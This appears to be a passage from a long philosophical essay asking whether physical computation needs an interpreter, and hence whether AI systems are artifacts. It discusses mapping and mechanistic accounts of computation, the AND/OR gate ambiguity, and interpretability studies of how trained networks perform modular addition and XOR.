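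The example is weaker than it looks. While the person is working, the marks affect what comes next, since a different mark would have led the person to write something else. Chalmers makes this point about the marks on paper in the Chinese Room. Once the person has finished, the page is a record of a computation, and it would be strange to say that the record is computing.

### Equal information

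In *The Physical Signature of Computation* (2024), Anderson and Piccinini, an electrical engineer and a philosopher, offer what Chalmers did without, a principled way to reject arbitrary groupings of states. They call their view the robust mapping account. It uses four criteria, which Kersten (2026), in *Neal Anderson & Gualtiero Piccinini, The Physical Signature of Computation*, explains in a review of the book:

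- **S (state).** There is a mapping from at least some of the system's physical states or forces to the inputs, states or outputs of the computation.
- **P (process).** Every transition in the computation corresponds to one or more changes that the system undergoes by physical law.
- **PCE (physical-computational equivalence).** Each physical state carries the same information about the course of the computation as the computational state to which it maps, neither more nor less.
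- **U (usability).** An agent could use the system to carry out the computation.

In *Descriptive Strength and the Adequacy of Implementation Claims*, the chapter that introduces the last two of four criteria, Anderson and Piccinini grade computational descriptions of physical systems by how many of the four they satisfy.

| Grade | Criteria satisfied | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | S and P | At most, the rock as a warning lamp |
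| Robust | S, P and PCE | A computing mechanism too large for anyone to operate |
| Strong | S, P, PCE and U | An ordinary digital computer |

Anderson and Piccinini hold that a system computes if it satisfies a robust description. Usability is their only criterion that mentions agents, and a system can compute without meeting that criterion. Their account therefore contradicts premise 2.

The rock shows how PCE works. In the lamp automaton, Red can follow either Off or Green, so knowing only that the automaton is in Red isn't enough to tell which state came before. But knowing that the rock is in *r*2 is enough to tell that the previous state was Off, and knowing that it is in *r*4 is enough to tell that the previous state was Green. PCE forbids grouping *r*2 and *r*4 together as Red because they carry more information about the course of the computation than Red does.

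A real lamp has a circuit that reaches the same voltage for Red from either direction, and the voltage carries no trace of how the circuit got there. A sufficiently detailed description might still reveal the lamp's past, for instance because the bulb is slightly warmer if it has just been green, but one can ignore the warmth because the voltage is enough to determine that the lamp is red and will turn green next. In the rock, if one ignores the differences between *r*2 and *r*4, there is no reason to expect that any remaining feature distinguishes both from *r*3, which is supposed to be Green. The philosopher Marcin Miłkowski, who has other complaints about the account, considers a similar attempt to avoid PCE by declaring some states irrelevant and also finds it unpromising.

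Chalmers's device with a record of its inputs seems to fail for the same reason. A program that tests for primes can be in the same state after many different series of inputs, but the record shows exactly which series the device received. Kersten reports that Anderson and Piccinini reject a Chalmers-style automaton argument because it violates PCE, although it satisfies S and P.

Curtis-Trudel (2024), in *Who's afraid of unlimited pancomputationalism?*, doubts that anyone needs a general criterion of this kind. A deck of cards counts as fifty-two cards or as one deck, and nobody infers from this that counting is trivial. People choose whichever description answers their question. Anderson and Piccinini reply that each count is objective once someone specifies the parts to count, whereas a grouping like Putnam's captures nothing about the rock's structure. They also distinguish computing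 from having a computational model, since meteorologists can model a storm on a computer even if the storm computes nothing.

The two sides are closer than they seem, because Anderson and Piccinini don't claim that a system has only one correct computational description. A system that implements a complicated computation may also implement simpler ones contained in it. Similarly, someone has to choose whether to count cards or decks, but that choice doesn't affect how many cards there are.

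### AND or OR

Excluding the rock doesn't settle which computation a system performs when it clearly does have the right structure. *The indeterminacy of computation* (Fresco, Copeland and Wolf 2021) discusses an electronic gate that works like Block's. Its output is high only when both inputs are high, so it computes AND if high means 1 and OR if high means 0.

Fresco and colleagues call the list of the gate's physical inputs and outputs its grounding function. Replacing the voltages in that list with symbols gives what they call a labelling. They insist that the grounding function is a scientific hypothesis that measurements can refute, so it is not up to the observer. But nothing about the gate favours one labelling over the other, so they conclude that it is indeterminate whether the gate computes AND or OR.

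Some functions avoid this problem because they stay the same when the labels 0 and 1 are swapped. A NOT gate, for example, still turns 0 into 1 and 1 into 0 after the swap. Such functions become rarer as the number of inputs grows. They make up 4 of the 16 functions with two binary inputs and one binary output, but only 1 in 65,536 of those with five inputs.

Anderson and Piccinini hold that physical computation is determinate, which seems to conflict with the fact that the same gate can be labelled as AND or OR. However, they trace the arguments for indeterminacy to arbitrary groupings of states, and swapping the labels 1 and 0 does not change which voltages are grouped together. So PCE can't determine whether the gate computes AND or OR, and it is not clear that it needs to, if the gate determinately computes the pattern that both labellings describe.

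Another gate, which Fresco and colleagues adapt from the philosopher Oron Shagrir, distinguishes three ranges of voltage. Two high inputs give a high output, two low inputs give a low output, and every other combination gives a medium output. If we count medium and high voltages as 1 and low voltages as 0, the gate computes OR. If we count high voltages as 1 and low and medium voltages as 0, it computes AND. High counts as 1 and low as 0 in both cases, so the difference comes from how we group the medium voltages, not from swapping the labels.

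PCE seems to exclude both readings. When an OR gate outputs 1, the output alone does not show whether both inputs were 1 or only one was. But this device gives a high output only when both inputs are high, so its physical state carries too much information for OR, much as *r*2 did. A low output raises the same problem for AND. The only reading without a mismatch treats the device as having three values, which is also how its circuit behaves. Fresco and colleagues find the device indeterminate between AND and OR, but Anderson and Piccinini have a good reason to answer that it computes neither.

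The dispute about the two-valued gate is therefore about labels, not causal structure. It still matters because labels affect which mathematical function people attribute to a machine. The 8-bit adder that returned 44 for 200 and 100 computes addition modulo 256 on the usual labelling. If one swaps 0 and 1 throughout, the same circuit computes *x* + *y* + 1 modulo 256, and it returns 6 for 2 and 3. The choice of labels doesn't affect which voltages follow which, but it does affect whether it is true that the circuit adds.

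Philosophers have proposed several ways to decide which computation a system performs. Shagrir, in *The Nature of Physical Computation*, holds that what a system computes depends partly on what its states represent. Fresco and colleagues note that this requires a theory of representation, which is at least as controversial as computation. Joe Dewhurst proposes identifying a computation by the physical voltages themselves. Fresco and colleagues object that an electrical AND gate and a hydraulic one would then compute different functions, as would two electrical AND gates that work at different voltages.

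A system's surroundings may also help settle which computation it performs. Fresco and colleagues describe a box that accepts two continuous quantities and outputs their sum. If the quantities are logarithms, the box multiplies the numbers they represent. For example, inputs of 2 and 3 with an output of 5 could stand for 100 × 1,000 = 100,000. Nothing inside the box shows which description is right. The same ambiguity arises in a neurone that helps a locust detect approaching objects and escape. Fresco and colleagues think that scientists can look for evidence in the neighbouring structures. If those structures supply logarithms and convert the result back, multiplication explains the locust's behaviour better than addition. This is relevant to premise 2 because the neighbouring structures are not interpreters. However, a sceptic could still ask Kripke's question about the whole locust.

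### Labels, partitions and grain

Searle and Lerchner argue that a system's dynamics count as computation only after a mind has assigned symbols to them. In *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism*, Ma and Kanai (2026) reply that this view conflates three tasks, which they call tiers.

At tier (i), someone attaches labels to a physical process, as in Lerchner's example of voltages that could be read as a melody or as stock prices. Ma and Kanai agree that these labels are observer-relative. At tier (ii), a scientist decides where the system's boundary lies, which variables describe it and what counts as intervening on it. Tier (iii) concerns how coarse or fine the description should be, which Ma and Kanai think the system's own dynamics can determine. One method is to choose the level of detail at which interventions are most informative about the states that follow.

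Ma and Kanai's main argument is that a choice at tier (ii) or (iii) can be wrong about the system, unlike a choice of label. Renaming a voltage from 1 to 0 changes no prediction, but a scientist who divides a circuit into the wrong components will predict effects that don't occur when someone intervenes on those components. Lerchner treats identifying any "hidden state" as another act of labelling. Ma and Kanai reply that identifying a state by what it does under intervention is a different operation from labelling it.

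They concede that nothing in a system determines its boundary or variables, so the answer at tier (iii) is independent of observers only after somebody has made a reasonable choice at tier (ii). Bishop and Nasuto, who think that physics does not settle where such boundaries lie, could object here. But the concession weakens the case less than it may seem to. Physicists also choose the variables they use to describe White's ice cube, and it melts whichever ones they choose.

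Ma and Kanai are interested in consciousness, so they go on to ask which computational properties could possibly matter to it. They propose two necessary criteria:

- **C1.** The property must stay the same when someone renames the system's variables without changing its dynamics.
- **C2.** The property must consist in an organisation of variables that constrain one another, and this organisation must show in how the system would respond to interventions.

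A gate's pattern of voltages passes C1, but its being an AND gate rather than an OR gate does not. C2 is more demanding. A bimetallic strip, which bends as it warms, responds reliably to intervention, but on a simple description it fails C2 because it has only one variable and so nothing for that variable to constrain. A lookup table that copies a network's answers also fails, because changing its stored entries doesn't have the effects that changing the network would. A Hopfield network, a small network whose units influence one another until they settle into a stored pattern, passes both criteria, though Ma and Kanai don't think it is a plausible candidate for consciousness.

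They also apply C2 to a standard chatbot built on a transformer, the kind of neural network most chatbots use. The activity inside the network is temporary, and whatever lasts is stored in the text of the conversation, in an external memory or in the weights. Since the system starts afresh with each session, they conclude that it lacks the internal organisation that C2 requires at the scale of one session to the next, however complex each pass through the network is.

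A chatbot that fails C2 may still compute, because C2 is a condition for the kinds of computation that might matter to consciousness. A pocket calculator that someone clears after every sum might also fail it at that scale. The verdict also depends on where one draws the system's boundary at tier (ii). If the boundary includes both the network and its external memory, more of what happens in one session can affect the next. Ma and Kanai give reasons for calling that memory external, but under their framework, theorists choose the boundary and then have to defend it.

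### How much of premise 2 is left

Williams (2024), in *It takes two to make a view go right*, objects that Anderson and Piccinini promise one account of computation but give two. They apply their robust mapping account to artifacts, but for brains they return to Piccinini's earlier mechanistic account, on which computing is the function of certain mechanisms. Williams thinks the mapping account explains when a system implements a given abstract computation, while the mechanistic account explains which systems compute at all. Kersten similarly wonders whether the mapping account makes the mechanistic one obsolete, and would have liked a discussion of how computational modelling works in cognitive science and neuroscience. Anderson and Piccinini regard the mapping account as an ingredient that can be added to the mechanistic one.

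The complaint matters here because the clearest examples of robust computation are devices whose designers chose what would count as 0 and 1, so Preston could accept all of them. A natural system that satisfied PCE would be better evidence against premise 2. Anderson and Piccinini believe brains are such systems but leave it to neuroscientists to find the evidence.

Miłkowski objects to the idea of medium independence. Anderson and Piccinini explain it by a system's degrees of freedom, the separate ways its state can vary, and by how these are organised. Miłkowski answers that the same terms can describe the explosion of hydrogen and oxygen. Two molecules of hydrogen and one of oxygen have 18 degrees of freedom in total, as do the two molecules of water they form. The reaction moves energy from some of these degrees of freedom to others. If he is right, medium independence does not distinguish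 computing from chemistry. The objection may prove less than he thinks, because the amount of energy released depends on the particular bonds between hydrogen and oxygen atoms, but it does show that the term needs a more careful definition.

None of these criticisms shows that people can interpret anything as computing anything. Chalmers's conditions and PCE both exclude the wall and the rock, and neither refers to an interpreter. Premise 2 holds only as a narrower claim about labels. Taken by itself, the two-valued gate computes AND only if somebody, or something in its surroundings, makes high count as 1.

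The narrower claim fits poorly with the argument about AI. According to Premise 1, an AI system is an AI system because of the computation it performs. Suppose a chatbot's engineers rewrote their manuals so that high voltages were 0 and low voltages were 1. Under the new labelling, many of the chip's circuits would compute different functions. But the same keystrokes would put the same shapes on the screen, and nobody would think the company had replaced its chatbot. The computation that makes the system the AI it is seems to be the pattern that stays the same under both labellings, and an interpreter does not have to supply it.

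Searle can still refuse to call the pattern a computation until someone uses it as one, as he did with the pattern in his brain that matched a text editor's. The mapping accounts do not refute him, because it is a premise of those accounts that the right structure is sufficient for computation. But they do make his position harder to defend, because he can no longer support it by pointing out that such patterns are everywhere. He also has to explain why a structure that exists without observers, and that determines what the machine will do next, should need an observer before it counts as computing.

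Kripke's problem about malfunction also remains open. Together, Chalmers's conditions and PCE can establish that the 8-bit adder implements addition modulo 256 on the usual labelling, but they cannot establish whether it is failing at ordinary addition.

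## Computation as the function of a mechanism

Whether the 8-bit adder is failing at ordinary addition depends on its purpose, which the mapping accounts leave out. Gualtiero Piccinini's *Physical Computation* (2015) makes purpose part of the definition of a computer. On this "mechanistic account", computers are for computing just as hearts are for pumping blood. The definition does not mention an interpreter, so if it is correct, premise 2 is false. But a computer gets its purpose from the people who make and use it, so someone could accept Piccinini's account, reject Searle's thesis and still class AI systems as artifacts.

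### The parts of the definition

In *Should Physical Computation be Understood Mechanistically?*, Symons (2019) quotes Piccinini's short definition of a physical computer as "a mechanism whose teleological function is to perform a physical computation". Physical computation is the manipulation of medium-independent vehicles according to a rule.

A mechanism is a set of parts whose organised activities produce whatever one is trying to explain. The water cycle is a mechanism that produces rain, but it isn't for anything, so it isn't working badly when less rain falls. A heart that beats at random intervals is working badly, even if a physiologist can fully explain how its parts produce that beat. In *Are There Teleological Functions to Compute?*, Coelho Mollo uses this contrast to separate what a part does from its teleological function, which is what the part is for.

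A vehicle is a physical quantity, such as the voltage on the adder's lines, whose values enter a system, change there and come out again. A rule pairs inputs, and sometimes internal states, with outputs, and the machine doesn't need to store it. The rule must depend only on differences between parts of the vehicle along certain dimensions. The adder's rule depends on which lines are high and which are low, not on the weight or colour of the wires.

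Medium independence is a stronger condition than being buildable in several ways. Fuentes, in *Computational Systems as Higher-order Mechanisms*, repeats Piccinini's example of a mousetrap, which may use a spring, a laser that drops a cage, or a hole under a piece of fabric. All of these have to catch a mouse, whereas a device that raises one number to the power of another can work on voltages, water pressures or anything else with enough distinguishable states.

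A planetary system fails the test because it has no purpose. A stomach has a purpose, but digestion is not medium-independent, because it consists of particular chemical changes to particular kinds of molecule. Searle's wall also has a purpose if somebody built it to hold up a roof, but bearing weight is not medium-independent either, and the molecular movements that match WordStar serve no purpose. A pocket calculator passes because people use it for arithmetic and its circuits follow a rule that depends only on differences between voltages.

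### Computing the wrong thing

Piccinini wants there to be a fact about whether a system has computed wrongly. In the blog post *The Importance of Miscomputation*, he attributes some miscomputations to malfunctions and others to mistakes by a designer, programmer or user. For example, if the adder's designer wanted ordinary addition but forgot the ninth output line, the adder gives 44 for 200 and 100, which is wrong even though nothing in the circuit has broken.

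Piccinini avoids Kripke's circle between program and malfunction by taking the standard of correctness from the machine's purpose. For computers, this is close to what Kripke had already accepted, that the designer's intentions determine what counts as correct. When a commenter on the post asked how miscomputation differed from Kripke's problem, Piccinini replied that Kripke was discussing people who follow rules, whereas miscomputation concerns brains and artificial computers. This is not a sufficient answer, because Kripke raised the same problem about machines.

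Brains are the harder case because they have no designer to consult. A bird might have a brain circuit that adds up the eggs in two parts of its nest, which never holds more than ten. If the circuit gives 4 for 2 and 3, the bird may lose an egg. The circuit has made an error whether its function is addition or quaddition, since both give 5. But because the two functions agree on every sum the bird encounters, its survival doesn't determine which one the circuit computes, so the mechanistic account does not fully answer Kripke. The account does provide a standard of success and failure for a limited range of inputs without an interpreter, and that may be all a counterexample to premise 2 requires.

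Tucker, in *Miscomputing Individualistically*, finds a problem within the account. A system miscomputes when it computes one function but should compute another, so a computer with a dead battery is malfunctioning but not miscomputing, because it isn't computing anything. Tucker imagines three devices of the same kind, all meant to put out at most 5 volts in response to a certain input. One does, another puts out 9 volts, and the third is so badly broken that it puts out nothing. If a device's purpose determined what it computes, all three would compute the same function, which seems absurd.

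Tucker's solution is to let a system's internal structure determine what it computes, while something outside it, such as a designer's intentions or an evolutionary history, determines what it *should* compute. The robust mapping account could explain how structure determines what a system computes. On the usual labelling, the adder would then compute addition modulo 256 whatever anyone wanted, and the designer's intentions would determine only whether it should. Tucker assumes for simplicity that systems always behave as their structure disposes them to, which sets aside the worn-out parts that concerned Kripke. But the division is sensible, and it is a bigger problem for premise 2 than Piccinini's own version, because even a chip would compute without any help from a mind.

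### Whose goals?

Piccinini (2020, quoted by Fuentes) holds that things of a certain type have a function if they play a causal role that regularly contributes to a goal of organisms. Dong and Piccinini, in *Rethinking Biological Functions*, list the biological goals as survival, development, reproduction and helping others. A neurone produces heat as well as electrical signals, but only the signals contribute to these goals. Because the contribution must be regular, headaches do not acquire the function of saving people from bombs if one happens to send someone out for painkillers just before a bomb destroys the office.

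The definition doesn't require a history of natural selection. A mutation that lets a bacterium digest a new sugar has a function as soon as it helps the bacterium survive, and a newly invented gadget can have one too.

The bird's circuit serves the bird's own goals, so no one else has to interpret it. A reader objected in the comments under Piccinini's post *Does Computation Require Representation?* that no program works without a human minder. Piccinini replied that organisms have to exist, but "there is no need for a mind external to the computation". If one were needed, a mind that computed would need another mind to interpret it, and so on.

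A computer serves somebody else's goals, which can include personal aims that have little to do with survival, such as winning at chess. The mechanistic account requires that someone benefit from the computation, but nobody has to interpret the machine's states. A chip that controls a car's brakes, for example, contributes to the driver's survival even if the driver has never heard of it.

On this account, Piccinini partly agrees with Searle. Suppose lightning struck some sand and fused it into a circuit exactly like the adder. Searle would deny that the circuit was computing until someone used it. Piccinini would have to agree, because the circuit would not yet contribute to any organism's goals. They disagree about brains, because a brain circuit already benefits an organism.

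A calculator left running after the last human has died is a harder case for Piccinini's account. On Preston's view, it goes on computing because its designers once assigned digits to its voltages. Piccinini grounds functions in current contributions, and no one would be left for calculators to help. A defender could count the help that calculators gave in the past, but functions would then depend on history, and Dong and Piccinini consider it an advantage of their account that functions do not.

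A computer may also serve several people with different goals. Symons observes that the purposes of most computers come from the demands of manufacturers' target markets. A manufacturer wants sales, a buyer wants translations, and a criminal who has broken into the machine wants to mine cryptocurrency on it. Any of these goals could give the machine a function to compute, so it is still a computer even though the goals differ. But Piccinini's definition doesn't specify whose goal should prevail when people disagree about the correct output, a question Buechner left open about users.

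The argument about AI therefore needs a different second premise. Premise 2 is false on Piccinini's account if brain circuits compute, but the account would still imply that a machine with no goals of its own computes only by serving the goals of others. Given premise 1, such a machine would be an AI system only because of the people it serves, and premise 3 would class it as an artifact.

Serving others isn't enough to make something an artifact, though. Microbes in a cow's gut help it digest grass, but nobody calls them artifacts, because they also have goals of their own. So the revised argument depends on an AI having none. Piccinini's definition implies that a neural network has no goals, because only organisms have them in the relevant sense and a network isn't an organism. This follows from the wording of the definition, not from anything discovered about networks. Philosophers who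 base functions on a history of selection have more reason to ask whether training could produce functions.

### Maley: is a lock a computer?

Maley (2023), in *Medium Independence and the Failure of the Mechanistic Account of Computation*, applies Piccinini's definition to a cylinder lock. The input is the pattern of heights along the key, the internal state is the position of the pins, and the output is whether the cylinder can turn. The rule depends only on the heights, so the key can be brass or steel, as long as it is rigid. The lock also has a purpose. Maley concludes that the lock is a computer by Piccinini's definition, and that so are lawn sprinklers, torque wrenches and the Watt governor, a device with spinning weights that regulates a steam engine.

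Piccinini can't exclude these devices for working with continuous quantities, because the definition is supposed to cover analog computers. He also can't exclude them for lacking a stored rule, since many computers have their rule built into the wiring.

He could instead count a rule as medium-independent only if somebody has defined it without mentioning anything physical, as computer scientists define abstract programs. Laptops would then compute and locks would not, but neither would brains, because nobody has defined the rules that neurones follow in this way. Neuroscientists could stipulate that neurones follow a medium-independent rule, but then they would be assuming that brains compute, when the account was supposed to help them find out whether brains do.

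Maley also rejects two arguments that Piccinini and Sonya Bahar gave in 2013 for the medium independence of neural signals. They pointed out that the signals are similar whether they come from the eyes or the ears, and that silicon circuits could produce them too. Maley answers that the similarity concerns what causes the signals, not which of their properties matter afterwards. He also argues that reproducing the signals in silicon would show only that they, like corkscrews, can be made in more than one way.

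Maley's most useful example is the differential gear. In a car, it lets the left and right wheels turn at different speeds on a bend. In old mechanical computers, the same kind of gear performed arithmetic on variables. Maley thinks the gear computes only in the computer, because there its rotation represents the value of a variable. On this view, computation requires representation, so a machine that turned meaningless strings of symbols into other meaningless strings would not be computing, even if it followed a program perfectly.

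A defender of Piccinini can distinguish the two gears without mentioning representation. If a mechanic replaced the car's differential with an electronic adder, the car would not move, because its wheels need torque. If an engineer made the same replacement in the mechanical computer and added suitable converters on either side, it would still produce the right sum. The car's gear, like a mousetrap, therefore has a medium-dependent job, and the computer's gear does not. Locks and sprinklers also seem to have medium-dependent jobs, since a lock has to hold a door shut and a sprinkler has to wet the grass. It is less clear whether a lock's pins do, because they compare the key with a fixed pattern, and in an electronic lock a chip does that job.

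This reply makes medium independence depend on what a part is for. To tell whether the gear was computing, someone would have to know its place in the machine and, ultimately, what people wanted the machine to do.

Fuentes defends the mechanistic account differently, by breaking computing mechanisms down into generalised components, such as logic gates, that physically different systems can share. This may not exclude the lock, since a five-pin lock looks much like five comparisons joined by AND.

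Maley's own view raises the question of what makes a machine's states represent anything. Rescorla, in a review of *Physical Computation*, agrees with Piccinini that not every computation involves representation, but argues that a computer can add *numbers* only if it can represent them. If a calculator's designers and users supply that representation, then arithmetic, at least, still depends on an interpreter. Maley expects different sciences to use different notions of representation, so an interpreter may not be necessary in every case.

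### Can anything have the function of computing?

Coelho Mollo, who defends the mechanistic account, worries about a possible conflict between its two main ideas, that computing is a mechanism's function and that computation does not depend on particular materials. On the leading theories, a thing gets its function from what it does for an organism, or from what earlier things of the same kind did. A heart has the function of pumping because muscle can contract and push blood along. Such effects depend on materials, so it is unclear how anything could acquire the function of computing.

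One response is that a mechanism computes if its function is to change certain physical quantities in a regular way. But then far too many things would compute, including cell membranes, which change concentrations of ions, and thermometers, in which the height of a column of mercury changes with heat. If the function instead had to involve one particular quantity, such as voltage, an electronic computer and a hydraulic one could never perform the same computation.

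Coelho Mollo's solution for designed computers is that the engineers' plan gives the machine a medium-independent function. The plan specifies logic gates and memory but no materials, and the engineers then look for materials that can carry it out. For a trained network, the plan does not cover the method that training produces.

Coelho Mollo's account of brains relies on functionalism. If someone replaced the neurones with parts made of another material, but kept the pattern of causes and effects among them and its connections to the senses and muscles, the system would contribute just as much to the organism's survival. The function therefore depends on the pattern rather than the material.

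Kripke's target was functionalism, so nobody can use this solution against him without first defending functionalism. Rescorla's doubt is more practical. He thinks research on perception and motor control makes no significant use of descriptions that leave out both representation and the brain's materials. The claim that brains are medium independent is therefore less secure than the same claim about computers, which matters because premise 2 is most vulnerable to a natural example.

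### Dewhurst: perspectives instead of purposes

Joe Dewhurst keeps the mechanisms but drops the claim that they have purposes independently of people's interests. He doubts that Piccinini's theory of purposes will succeed and thinks it may be circular. Scientists can't tell what a mechanism contributes to survival until they know how it works, but on Piccinini's account they need to know its function before they can identify its working parts. This is a reasonable worry about method, but it doesn't show that there is no fact about a mechanism's function to discover.

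Dewhurst proposes that a mechanism has the function of computing only relative to an explanatory perspective. A scientist who wants to explain how a laptop computes will divide it into transistors and memory, whereas one who wants to explain how it sheds heat will look at the fans and the power supply. The physical structure still limits which descriptions are correct. A description that groups voltages together is wrong if the circuit responds to them differently, whatever the scientist wants to explain. Dewhurst accepts that almost every physical system computes something from some perspective, but not that any system computes everything.

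Coelho Mollo replies in *Against Computational Perspectivalism* that a perspective need not be so easy to adopt. Somebody can treat a lamp as computing the identity function just to make a point, but a scientific perspective includes shared methods and standards. By those standards, biologists have no reason to call digestion a computation, because doing so adds little to what they know.

Coelho Mollo nonetheless thinks perspectivalism is unstable. If a perspective only directs attention to causal structure that is already there, Dewhurst's view is the same as Chalmers's and cannot explain miscomputation. If a perspective reveals what a system is really supposed to do, the view depends on purposes after all. The remaining possibility is that a perspective *creates* the standard of correctness, but then computation would depend on observers and could not help explain how observers come to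 exist. Searle would not mind that result, and Dewhurst accepts it, so it is an objection only for people who want a computational theory of the mind.

Coelho Mollo points out that a computer's function can depend on what its designers and users intended and still be objective, because there are facts about what they intended. A historian could be wrong about what a machine was for. This kind of objectivity doesn't undermine the argument that every AI is an artifact, which requires only that a computer's function depend on minds.

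| Version | What makes a chip compute | Whose role it involves |
|---|---|---|
| Piccinini | Its structure and its contribution to organisms' goals | Users and designers |
| Coelho Mollo | Its structure and the function its designers gave it | Mainly designers |
| Tucker | Its structure alone | Designers, among others, but only for what it *should* compute |
| Dewhurst | Its structure, relative to an explanatory perspective | Scientists |
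| Maley | A mechanism that processes representations | Depends on what makes its states represent |

For Piccinini, Coelho Mollo and Tucker, a brain can compute without any designer, user or scientist, whereas for Dewhurst it computes only relative to a scientist. Dewhurst's version therefore favours premise 2 the most, since even natural systems would compute only relative to someone, but it does the least to show that AI systems are artifacts. A heart is a pump relative to questions about circulation, and a physiologist who asks those questions does not turn it into an artifact. The designers and users in Piccinini's version more plausibly make a chip an artifact, because they gave it a job as well as a description.

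## Are the algorithms in trained networks found or assigned?

No one chose the method a trained network uses to get its answers, whereas a calculator's designers chose how it adds. If researchers can correctly identify the network's method, they seem to have discovered a computation, not assigned one. As Preston would point out, the chip's designers still chose what counts as a 0 or a 1, but that choice didn't determine which algorithm the weights would come to contain. Interpretability research, the study of how trained networks work inside, is therefore evidence about premise 2. This evidence is unusually good because researchers can read and change every number in the network, while neuroscientists have no such access to a brain.

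### Adding by turning a dial

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a small transformer to add modulo 113, as if on a clock with 113 hours. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) gives the example 55 + 71 = 13, since 126 is 13 more than 113. The network trained on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers. At first it only memorised these pairs and did badly on the others. After about 10,000 passes through the training data, it became almost perfect on the others too.

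Nanda and colleagues then worked out the method. The network turns each number into an angle, adds the angles, and picks the number whose own angle matches the total:

```
55  ->  55/113 of a turn  =  175.2°
71  ->  71/113 of a turn  =  226.2°
                  total   =  401.4°, the same direction as 41.4°
13  ->  13/113 of a turn  =   41.4°
```

The network represents a number *a* by the sine and cosine of *wa*, where *w* is 2π*k*/113 for some whole number *k*. It combines the two inputs using the identity cos(*wa*)cos(*wb*) − sin(*wa*)sin(*wb*) = cos(*w*(*a* + *b*)) and the matching identity for sines, then gives each candidate answer *c* a score of cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*)). The right answer, 13, scores 1, but with *k* = 1 the wrong answers 12 and 14 would score 0.998. The network avoids such near-ties by using five values of *k*: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. If all five counted equally, 13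 would score 5, while 12 and 14 would each score about −2.

The best evidence for this account is that the network's accuracy fell to chance when Nanda and colleagues deleted the five frequencies from its activity, but rose slightly when they deleted the other 95% of frequencies.

Some of this description depends on labels. If someone renames every number by doubling it modulo 113, the network still adds under the new names, but frequency 14 becomes frequency 7. If they instead rename each number by adding 1 to it, the same network computes *x* + *y* − 1, much as the 8-bit adder computed a different function when 0 and 1 changed places. Under either renaming, the network still converts its inputs into angles and combines them by rotation.

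### Testing an attribution by swapping parts

Researchers have since developed a general way to test such claims, called causal abstraction. Suppose the hypothesis is that a language model adds two-digit numbers as a child does, with a carry. The test goes like this:

1. Write down the algorithm, including its intermediate variables. Here one variable is the carry, which is 1 if the ones digits add up to more than 9.
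2. Choose a mapping that links the carry to some part of the network's activity.
3. Run the network on 27 + 64, which needs a carry, and on 18 + 11, which does not.
4. Run 27 + 64 again, but replace the part linked to the carry with its value from the run on 18 + 11.
5. Compare the result with the algorithm's. Without the carry, the algorithm gives 81 instead of 91.

If the network also answers 81, the hypothesis passes one test. Researchers repeat the swap for many pairs of sums and report how often the prediction holds, a figure they call interchange intervention accuracy. The method applies Chalmers's requirement that an implementation also behave correctly in circumstances that did not arise.

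In the simplest version, each variable of the algorithm corresponds to its own group of neurons. But training usually spreads a piece of information over many neurons, each of which also carries other information. Researchers therefore recombine the neurons' activity before matching it to variables, usually by rotating the axes along which it is measured. They train the rotation to make the swaps succeed as often as possible, which risks producing a mapping that gives the right results whatever the network is doing.

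### Same answers, different methods

In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong and colleagues (2023) reported that transformers trained on modular addition do not all use the same method. *Clustering and Alignment* (2024) summarises the finding as a choice between two algorithms, the "clock" and the "pizza". The clock adds angles, as above. The pizza uses the point midway between the two numbers on the circle. If the numbers are nearly opposite each other, that point is close to the centre and gives a weak signal, so the network's confidence depends on how far apart they are. *Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026) cites a measure of this dependence that was 0.85 for a clock network and 0.17 for a pizza network. It also warns that a good fit is not enough to tell the two apart, because the clock's formulas account for 81% of the variation in artificial data generated by the pizza method.

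The finding is now in dispute. *On the geometry and topology of representations* (Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues, 2025) compares hundreds of circuits and concludes that the supposed clock and pizza networks implement the same algorithm. It studies all the neurons behind a representation as one group instead of interpreting them individually. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) describes two-layer networks differently, as taking a kind of majority vote among frequencies. Searle might say that researchers are only deciding what counts as the same algorithm. That is partly true, since someone has to choose how finely to distinguish algorithms. But researchers can measure whether a network's confidence varies with the distance between its inputs.

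He, Wu and colleagues (2026) leave less room for doubt in *Same behavior, different mechanism*. They trained 30 networks to track whether a sequence contained an odd or even number of 1s, and all 30 were always right. They then swapped activations to find the smallest set of units in each network that carried the running answer. This set had two units in ten networks, three in nineteen and four in one. The counts depend on how often a swap must succeed for a set to qualify (here 90% of the time), but once someone chooses that threshold, the networks determine the counts.

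He and colleagues also worked out when a finite number of experiments can settle a claim about a mechanism. Roughly, they can do so only if every mechanism that would make the claim false would produce detectably different results. In one example, two networks have identical inputs and outputs, but the units in one feed back into one another, while those in the other form a one-way chain. No test of inputs and outputs at the networks' response delay could tell them apart, but recording a single internal unit gave odds of 20 to 1 after about 17 trials. In language models of up to 7.6 billion parameters, He and colleagues established 220 of the 223 claims they tested about which components carry an answer. These claims are less detailed than a full algorithm, but they describe how a network works, and experiments could have refuted them.

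### Tens of thousands of readings

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) asked in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* whether the usual tests single out one explanation of how a network works. They trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute XOR, which outputs 1 if exactly one of its two inputs is 1. The network was small enough for them to try nearly every candidate explanation.

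In one search, Méloux and colleagues ran every possible sub-network, or circuit, by itself and found 85 that computed XOR perfectly. They then looked for ways to read each circuit's neurons as logic gates, and found an average of 536 per circuit, or 45,543 in total. In another search, they started with two algorithms that build XOR out of simpler gates and looked for places in the network where each might be. They found 159 mappings that passed every swap, including some for each algorithm. They did not count readings that differ only by exchanging 0 and 1, so this ambiguity is different from that of Block's gate.

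As the networks' hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit readings rose from 38 to 910,000. The number fell when a network had to learn several gates at once, but it stopped falling beyond four gates. Méloux and colleagues still found 3,209 working circuits in the last few layers of a bigger network trained to tell handwritten 0s from 1s.

These figures may support Searle less than they seem to, because they combine two different things. The 85 circuits may mostly reflect redundancy in the network. A building can have several staircases to the top floor, and nobody has to choose which of them is real. A circuit that works by itself also may not be the one the whole network relies on.

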